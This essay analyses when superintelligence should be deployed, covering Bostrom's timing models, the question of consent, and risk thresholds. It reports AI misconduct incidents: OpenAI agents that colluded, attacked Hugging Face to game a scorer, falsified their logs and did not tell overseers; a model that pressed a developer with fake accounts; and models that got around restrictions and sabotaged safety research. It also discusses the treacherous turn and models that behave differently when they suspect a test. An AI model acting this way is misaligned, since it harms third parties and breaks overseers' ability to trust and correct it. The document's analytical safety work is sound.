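Until now the models have assumed that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study the real thing and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, where such a system exists already, he assumes that the risk falls:

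- at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years
- at 25 percent a year for the next year
- at 5 percent a year for five years
- at 2 percent a year after that

The risk falls by almost half over the first two periods. If it starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best choice is to wait 1.3 years, until the burst of progress ends. By then, a starting risk of 50 percent has fallen to about 26 percent. If the risk starts at 80 percent or more, the best choice is to wait 6.3 years.

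If time is less useful for safety before the system exists than just after, developers should build the system quickly and then pause before using it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where the system would normally take five years to build and the risk starts at 20 percent, the ideal would be to have it immediately and study it for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years. He acknowledges that people may have little control over how long it takes to build the system.

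The size of the burst is an assumption, though it fits Amodei's view that safety researchers learn more from capable models than from weak ones. If researchers found that more capable models did not help them remove dangerous faults, the case for hurrying to build such models would be much weaker.

Evidence that people will live much longer even without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose it became clear that treatments developed without superintelligence would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Bostrom calculates that waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. But weaker AI systems might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, and this would shorten the best pause.

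One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, though Bostrom admits it could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives. He considers this another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

### Letting tests decide

In the models above, people know the risk and choose a launch date in advance. Bostrom's last model drops both assumptions.

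1. When the system first exists, its risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Nobody knows which, and each is equally likely.
2. Safety work lowers the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the previous model.
3. Developers run a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The chance that the system fails is equal to its risk at that moment.
4. After each result, they use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the seven starting levels.
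5. About every 18 days, they choose whether to launch or keep waiting. A computer works backwards from the end of the period to find the best choice for every combination of date and beliefs.

The average starting risk is 50 percent. In the scenario where the system already exists, the first test comes after about two months, when safety work has lowered the average to 40 percent. The system therefore has a 60 percent chance of passing. A pass lowers the estimated risk to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The probability-weighted average is still 40 percent, as the conservation of expected evidence requires.

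The next table compares the best fixed delay with the best policy that responds to tests. Waits are averages, measured from when the system first exists.

| Scenario | Wait without tests | Wait with tests | Risk without tests | Risk with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, later progress 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| System exists now, later progress 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
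| System exists in 5 years, later progress 5% a year | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |

Testing improves the expected outcome in all three scenarios, though not always by making the launch safer. In the second scenario, good results let people launch two years earlier on average, which saves enough lives to outweigh a slightly higher risk.

Under this model, people commit to how they will respond to evidence before they see it, as with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the first scenario, a system that starts with a 1 percent risk launches after 1.4 years on average, while one that starts at 99 percent launches after 8.9 years, when its risk would still be about 38 percent. Repeated failures can delay a launch for years, but the policy eventually allows a launch at a risk that many people would reject.

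Bostrom says the tests can separate "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones, but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The model also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests, which might not be true of a system that could recognise them. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when the results are bad.

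### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom worries that a real pause might do harm even when a delay would be best in theory. It could drive AI research into secret or military projects. If computer chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to support another when it mattered, and a temporary one could become permanent.

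He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders are only a few months ahead, which is shorter than most of the delays in his tables.

A commenter argues that most of these dangers arise only if a pause fails, since a successful one would also stop secret projects and chip improvements. That is largely right, but people who propose a pause have to consider how likely it is to fail. The danger of a pause becoming permanent remains even if everyone obeys it.

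### What people want besides longer lives

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives, and that they also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their world to be one they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He accepts that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

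That last concession matters because the model measures the harm of extinction only by the years that living people would lose. It therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. A commenter points out that killing 97 percent of humanity to give the rest very long lives would be monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same, and that many people also object to such unequal outcomes. These are fair reasons to treat the cases differently, but they don't make the gamble more attractive.

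Other commenters fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which the model leaves out. If failure were valued at minus 1,400 good years, the 97 percent limit would fall to about 49 percent. Bostrom points out that the model also errs in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If people survived and lived well, the tolerable risk of misalignment would be higher than the tolerable risk of extinction.

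### People who do not exist yet

The person-affecting view is a surprising choice for Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)" is to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might live in the future, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. The 2026 paper leaves that perspective for later work.

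In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström notes that Bostrom still believes superintelligence could cause extinction. Bostrom has only changed whose interests he counts, so his paper gives readers no reason to think the danger is smaller than they thought in 2014.

A commenter who reran the simplest timing model found that even a little concern for future generations justifies a much longer delay. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, a purely self-interested population waits 8 months, and each person can expect 1,120 more years of life. If people gave up a tenth of those years, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008 years each, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 percent. With the same sacrifice, every delay in Bostrom's first set of results rose to at least four years.

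*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also found that self-interested people should take greater risks than would be best for humanity. But Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity too.

Another commenter compared the person-affecting argument to the reasoning of a sociopath who will risk other people's lives to avoid dying. The commenter added that earlier generations could have used the same argument to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and might well have ended human history. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view deserves some weight alongside others, though he doesn't consider it correct on its own, and that working out what each view implies is normal in philosophy. He added that governments spend much more on living citizens than on people in the distant future. The commenter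 agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any will exist.

Häggström finds Bostrom's defence too convenient, because it lets Bostrom present striking conclusions in favour of speed and then disown them as the results of one perspective. Bostrom does write that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself. But he states without qualification in the paper's first sentence that superintelligence is "not like playing Russian roulette", and a reader could easily take the surgery comparison as his overall judgement.

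### Who consents to the operation

A heart patient decides for themselves and risks only their own life, but a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill people who would rather have lived out their remaining years without it.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the best time to launch differs widely from person to person. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live does best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left does best to wait until it is about 13 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

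Bostrom considers the opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favour the young and a later launch. He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That suggests old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

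Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks most people would react with disbelief to an offer of a thousand years of life in return for even a 1 percent chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks may be asking too much. He proposes instead that nobody build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

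When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but may still want an analysis of the options. People can study what each choice would lead to without settling who should choose. He also thinks the actual decision probably won't come from the fairest or most legitimate process. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give any company or government the right to act on the result. Someone could accept every number in the paper and still think a launch without broad consent would be wrong.

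## Whether the behaviour of present AI systems tells us about superintelligence

In his model of testing, Bostrom assumes that more dangerous systems fail their tests more often. If this also holds for superintelligence, years of good behaviour from AI systems would be a strong reason to expect abundance. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does not hold for superintelligence.

### The first try

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before any AI could kill everyone or take control from the time after. In the earlier period, developers can watch a system go wrong, fix it and try again, but in the later one a serious fault may leave nobody able to fix anything. Developers can therefore test their methods only on systems too weak to do fatal harm, and the methods must work the first time anyone uses them on a system that could.

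In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. He argues that developers can't safely put an AI in such a situation to see what it does, so they have to study it in safe situations and infer how it would behave in dangerous ones.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI systems will gain power through many intermediate stages rather than in a single jump, and that developers will find and fix faults at each stage. Microsoft's power grew gradually in this way. Two people founded the company in 1975, and decades later most large organisations depended on its software. Customers, rivals and courts had time to respond to what it did, and in 1998 the US government sued it for abusing its position.

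The Microsoft example supports the claim that power usually grows in stages. But Microsoft never became able to ignore the courts, and the first-try claim is about a system that could defeat everyone trying to correct it. Gradual progress can also lead to such a system, and there would still be a first one. It would have a close predecessor, because the last system that couldn't win would be much like the first that could. Having that predecessor helps only if AI behaves the same way before and after it becomes able to win.

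The speed of progress determines how close the predecessor would be. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares criticises their extinction story for relying on an invented technique that makes one AI far cleverer when it runs on more chips. The reviewer, who puts the chance of disaster below 25 percent, finds it more plausible that many competing AIs will improve over several years. Companies would then have some time to catch AIs that are starting to become dangerous. He suspects Yudkowsky and Soares think companies would waste that time.

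So the reply from gradual progress needs more than time. Four things have to happen at each stage:

1. The fault appears while the system is still too weak to do irreparable harm.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Developers remove the fault itself, and not just its visible signs.
4. The repair still works in stronger systems.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known reason for doubting that an AI's good behaviour will last. An AI with goals its developers would reject has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because otherwise they would retrain it or shut it down. The cleverer it becomes, the better it understands this, and the better it behaves. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason and may stop cooperating, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. If he is right that this could happen, AI systems might behave better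 every year until one causes a disaster.

A helpful AI can become harmful without ever having deceived anyone. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it is. When it becomes clever enough, it discovers that it can achieve the same goal better by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

Under Bayes' rule, good behaviour might be only weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is secretly dangerous, and that it would behave well in a test 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 95 percent of the time if it were safe. Good behaviour then lowers the probability of danger only to about 9.5 percent, while bad behaviour raises it to about 18 percent.

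More tests help only if their results are independent. Passing a hundred independent tests would reduce the probability of danger to about 0.05 percent. But a system that hides its faults in one test will probably hide them in the others. If nine in ten dangerous systems hid their faults in every test, those systems would pass as often as safe ones, and no number of passes could reduce the probability of danger below about 9 percent.

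A chatbot that can't recognise a test or stick to a plan can't fake good behaviour for long, so its behaviour is good evidence about its motives. But it is also very unlike a superintelligence. More capable models are closer to one, and also better able to mislead people. Amodei is probably right that researchers learn more about what goes wrong from capable models, but that doesn't mean these models' good behaviour is more reassuring.

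When Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026, their larger disagreement depended partly on how much weight to give AIs' good behaviour. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Patel, who hosted the discussion, identified two main disagreements. The first was whether AI will rapidly improve itself in the next few years. The second was how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and how much it matters that current AIs "by and large, seem to be pretty nice".

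We can reasonably give this niceness some weight, because developers build each generation of models with methods much like those they used for the last, and several generations have been mostly pleasant to deal with. If each generation differs only a little from the one before, the next one will probably be pleasant too. But all this experience comes from models that people could correct and that developers rewarded for being nice.

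The two disagreements are connected. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave time to observe many more generations of models. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If he is right, the niceness of today's models would have to survive a huge increase in ability within a year or two. So someone who agrees with Kokotajlo that niceness proves little so far could still be less worried than he is, because they expect more time to learn.

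### The attack on Hugging Face

Testing and fixing AI systems may be making them safer, or it may only be teaching them to look safe. The incidents and test results of 2026 are the main evidence on which is happening.

The worst known incident of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task step by step, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examines what the agents did next.

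About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many worked together on ways to fool the program that would score their work. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent managed it, though only in small trials.

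Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most carried on. One agent did not delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using its unauthorised access. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did.

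An incident like this would be very surprising if present methods already made AI reliably obedient, so it is strong evidence against that view. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress in safety is real or only apparent, because it is about equally likely in either case. Even if testing and fixing work well, an unfinished research model with an impossible task might fail in this way before anyone has fixed it. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of such a model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. If models are only learning to look safe, they would also fail like this wherever they had not yet learned to look safe.

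The agents reasoned openly about cheating and showed little interest in disguising that reasoning. This is mildly reassuring, because agents planning a treacherous turn would be very unlikely to leave such a clear account of their thinking. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that tampered with records wanted to mislead the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI. But they learned to falsify evidence when they believed it would raise their score, and a system could use the same skill against people.

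The incident also fits part of the gradual-progress reply, since a serious fault appeared while AI was still too weak to do irreparable harm. It is less clear whether people respond in time. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Its own systems remained compromised after 13 July, where the investigation stopped. Cotra, giving her own opinion in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Amodei cited the attack as a reason to slow down.

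Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records to study, so they relied on AI agents to do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators took some time to catch the agents' errors and could not rule out that the agents had lied. OpenAI did not let the investigators question the main model involved, which it said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigation also left open what someone deciding about superintelligence would most like to know, whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

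### Attacks on people the model thought were simulated

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident in July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using agents from several models with access to the live internet. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other models' 79 runs produced one. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

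Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it sincerely believed this, its attacks would be weak evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. AISI researchers therefore rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and studied the model's reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

Mythos 5 again frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

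This is good advice, because a model that can always find a reason to think it is in a simulation can excuse any behaviour. By the conservation of expected evidence, someone who dismisses bad behaviour whenever a model thinks it is in a simulation also cannot count good behaviour under the same conditions as reassuring.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cases were best understood as a result of that mistake and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it later backed away from this claim. The mistake explains how Claude could reach real systems,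 but not why Claude failed to realise that they were real, or what it would have done if it had.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the four incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because most of those records probably involved no opportunity to break into anything, and Claude itself did the second stage of the search.

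In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported more cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune reported that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

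These cases are about as likely whether models are becoming safer or only learning to look safe, since both allow for many faults in 2026. The slow detection matters more, because developers can't repair a fault until someone notices it. A two-month delay does little damage when the result is a false tip that the police treat as spam, but if AI progress speeds up, developers could train a stronger model in that time.

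The first fixes changed how the models were tested rather than the models themselves. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and changes to how researchers design them. These precautions are sensible, but if a model can no longer reach the internet during tests, the absence of further attacks won't be evidence that its motives have improved.

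### Safer models or more suspicious ones

The most encouraging figures of 2026 come from a test of whether models stay within a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 percent.

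We would expect a fall this large if developers had found a fault and fixed it. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic acknowledges that it makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

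A model exactly as prone to misbehave as Mythos 5 could in principle show the whole improvement just by behaving perfectly whenever it suspected it was being tested.

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Violations it would commit |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 50% | 19.5% |
| 80% | 7.8% |
| 92% | 3.1% |
| 96% | 1.6% |

An unchanged model would therefore match Mythos 5.2's score if it suspected a test in 92 percent of scenarios. AISI's figure shows that suspicion can be that common, though the figure comes from a different test. A model may also consider that it might be in a test without believing it, let alone behaving differently because of it.

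There is some evidence that training caused part of the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the limits in 3.3 percent of the same scenarios, almost as low a rate as Mythos 5.2's, although it apparently said less often that it suspected a test. If suspicion were the whole explanation, Opus 5.5 should have broken the limits noticeably more often. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model may suspect a test without saying so, and Opus 5.5 may never have been as prone to misbehave as Mythos 5.

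XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. Both organisations had access to the models and the records, but they could not settle the question by looking at behaviour alone.

AISI also tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. None did so unprompted. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. In earlier rounds of testing, models had often refused to help with safety research, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. Some faults therefore seem to disappear from one model to the next, though not from every model at once. AISI again gave evaluation awareness as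 a caveat.

Someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely might judge a fall from 39 to 3.1 percent to be 1.5 times as likely if models are becoming safer as it would be under the other hypothesis. That would raise their probability of real progress from 50 to 60 percent. They might judge such widespread suspicion to be 0.8 times as likely, since clever models will notice tests in either case, which would lower the probability to about 55 percent. Other people will choose different ratios, but it would be hard to justify one large enough to settle the question.

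Future results may be even harder to interpret. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write out while they work, which is how investigators learned what the Hugging Face attackers were thinking. AISI has been tracking the properties that make this monitoring possible, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected. If this continues, a fall in reported incidents could mean that models misbehave less or that monitors catch them less often.

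### METR's review of Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through their behaviour unnoticed, partly because of experience with earlier ones. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

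This applies the reply from gradual progress to a single step, where it is fairly persuasive. It is less persuasive over many steps. If each new generation has a 98 percent chance of being as safe as the last, the chance that safety holds through ten new generations is about 82 percent. And if the largest step comes last, when AI research is moving fastest, 98 percent may be too high for that step.

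METR assessed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

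The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more here than the agreement. If a model is safe because it is weak, it is almost as likely to have a good safety record with bad goals as with good ones. That record can justify using the model, but it is almost no evidence that a superintelligence will be safe, because a superintelligence by definition lacks the weakness that kept the model harmless.

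### What would separate real safety from its appearance

Researchers could learn more by recording the numbers passing through a model's network as it works and searching for a pattern that appears when the model suspects a test. If they found one, they could suppress it and run the sandbox test again. The model should still break the limits in about 3 of 100 scenarios if it had really become safer, but in something like 39 if it had only become suspicious.

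The two hypotheses make such different predictions that a single such experiment could provide more evidence than thousands of passes on ordinary tests. Its main weakness is that researchers might suppress the wrong pattern. If there were a one in five chance of that, a model that behaves well only in tests would still have a one in five chance of behaving well, so good behaviour could favour real safety by at most about five to one, no matter how many scenarios they ran. Researchers would also need to check any bad behaviour, since interfering with the network might simply have confused the model. They could reduce both doubts by first trying the method on models they had deliberately trained to behave well only in tests.

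Comparing tests with ordinary use would also help. If a model breaks rules in 3 percent of tests and in 3 percent of similar real tasks, its test results probably reflect how it ordinarily behaves. A rate of 30 percent in the real tasks would show that they don't. Developers would have to use tasks where a violation does little harm, and a model that behaves well in those might still behave badly when it had a chance to take control.

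Testing whether repairs last as AI becomes more capable would give better evidence about superintelligence. Developers could publish a repair, predict how often the fault will appear in their next few generations of models, and then train those models without new patches for it. If the fault stayed rare while the models became far more capable, that would favour the view of Barnett and colleagues. If it came back in a new form with each generation and developers had to patch it again, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect patches to hide strange behaviour.

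A very cautious misaligned system might pass even this test by behaving well until it was certain it could win. This is why Carlsmith's plan for safe AI includes making sure that a system isn't faking good behaviour before relying on how it behaves in safe situations. Lasting repairs and evidence from inside the models would therefore be much stronger together than either alone.

The strength of such evidence would still depend on how different the next system was. If a repair had held through five generations of AI systems, we would have good reason to expect it to hold in a sixth that was slightly more capable, but less reason if the sixth were the first that could overpower everyone trying to correct it.

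## How probable a catastrophe must be to outweigh abundance

Even much better evidence about AI systems would leave some chance of catastrophe. Whether people should accept that chance depends on how much better abundance would be than the present, and how much worse catastrophe would be.

### The threshold for a single choice

Imagine that people must choose, once and for all, between building superintelligence and never building it. Call the value of abundance A, the value of carrying on without superintelligence N, and the value of catastrophe C. If building leads to catastrophe with probability p and otherwise to abundance, its expected value is

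(1 − p) × A + p × C

This is greater than N when

p < (A − N) / (A − C)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. It is the gain from abundance over the present, divided by the difference between abundance and catastrophe.

Suppose the present is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. If abundance is worth 1.1, the risk of catastrophe outweighs it when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9 percent. If abundance is worth 2, this threshold rises to 50 percent. If abundance is worth 2 but catastrophe is worth minus 100, the threshold falls to 1 divided by 102, or about 1 percent.

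| Value of abundance | Catastrophe worth 0 | Catastrophe worth −1 | Catastrophe worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 50% |

Extinction has a value of 0 if the only loss that counts is the life that people now alive would have had. Its value is negative if the loss of future generations also counts. A future in which people survive but wish they had not also has a negative value.

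A warning sign that raises p from 5 to 17 percent should change the decision of someone whose threshold is 9 percent, but not that of someone whose threshold is 50 percent. Evidence can also move the threshold itself. If half of the futures without a catastrophe left most people no better off than now, the average value of those futures would fall from 2 to 1.5, and the threshold would fall from 50 to 33 percent. The threshold would rise if superintelligence removed other dangers. For example, if the world without superintelligence faced a 10 percent chance of extinction from nuclear war or engineered diseases, N would be 0.9 and the threshold would be 55 percent.

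### How much more wealth is worth

The values in the formula measure how good life is, not how rich people are. A hundred times today's income would probably not make life a hundred times as good, because people buy what they need most first. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles I. Jones (2023) works out how much risk people should accept given this.

Economists use a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion to describe how fast extra consumption loses value. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

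Jones sets the scale by how much Americans pay for safety, which suggests they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With a coefficient of 2, life today is worth 6 units. Doubling consumption adds half a unit, doubling it again adds a quarter, and so on, so even infinite consumption would bring the total only to 7. The threshold for gaining infinite consumption would be 1 in 7, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually bring part of that gain without the risk, and allowing for this halves the threshold to about 7 percent.

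The table gives Jones's thresholds for three kinds of abundance, assuming that any extinction happens at once. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
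| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the threshold far more than unlimited wealth does. A second century of life does not lose value the way a second car does, and Jones points out that it comes "in the same units" as the risk of death. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent should favour building superintelligence if they expect it to double lifespans, but oppose it if they expect only riches. Strong evidence that ageing is incurable could therefore reverse their decision even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same.

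The model also implies that people will disagree because their circumstances differ. The poor have more reason than the rich to gamble on growth, provided it would reach them, because extra consumption is worth most to people who have little.

### Why another model gives much lower thresholds

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth would explode only if AI also took over the main decisions, since waiting for people to decide would slow it down. In their scenarios, AI that makes these decisions can cause extinction, either because it has harmful goals from the start or because it begins with good goals but refuses to let anyone correct them when circumstances change.

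The probability of disaster is therefore

p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the chance that such AI arrives, p2 that it takes over, p3 that its goals are wrong from the start, and p4 that it resists later correction. If each is 50 percent, the first route contributes 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent in all.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how high a risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept to raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. They discount the future by 3 percent a year. The answer is about 45 percent if risk aversion is 1, 0.28 percent if it is 1.5, the value they consider realistic, and roughly 0.001 percent if it is 2. They conclude that the planner would probably avoid developing such AI unless it were almost completely safe.

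These thresholds are far below Jones's, largely because of how Growiec and Prettner set the scale. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to keep a person alive, and they treat life at that minimum as worth nothing. Their results fit a present level of about 47,000 times the minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. People that far above the minimum already have nearly everything consumption can give them, so abundance would add almost nothing.

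Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries. Replacing 47,000 with 50 in Growiec and Prettner's formulas gives very different thresholds.

| Risk aversion | Present consumption 47,000 times the minimum | 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The 0.28 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how safe superintelligence must be. Jones's scale is easier to defend because it starts from what people pay to avoid dying. But in both models, wealth alone justifies only a small risk if extra wealth loses its value quickly.

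Growiec and Prettner take their preferred value for risk aversion from studies of individuals, and they warn that nobody knows whether it also describes how humanity should treat extinction. They add that the people who will make the decision, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, may be much more willing to take risks than most people.

### Spending to reduce the risk

Even a risk worth taking can justify spending a lot of money to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI with COVID, which threatened Americans with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output by limiting economic activity in response. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which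 is more than the country produces per person in a year.

How much to spend also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

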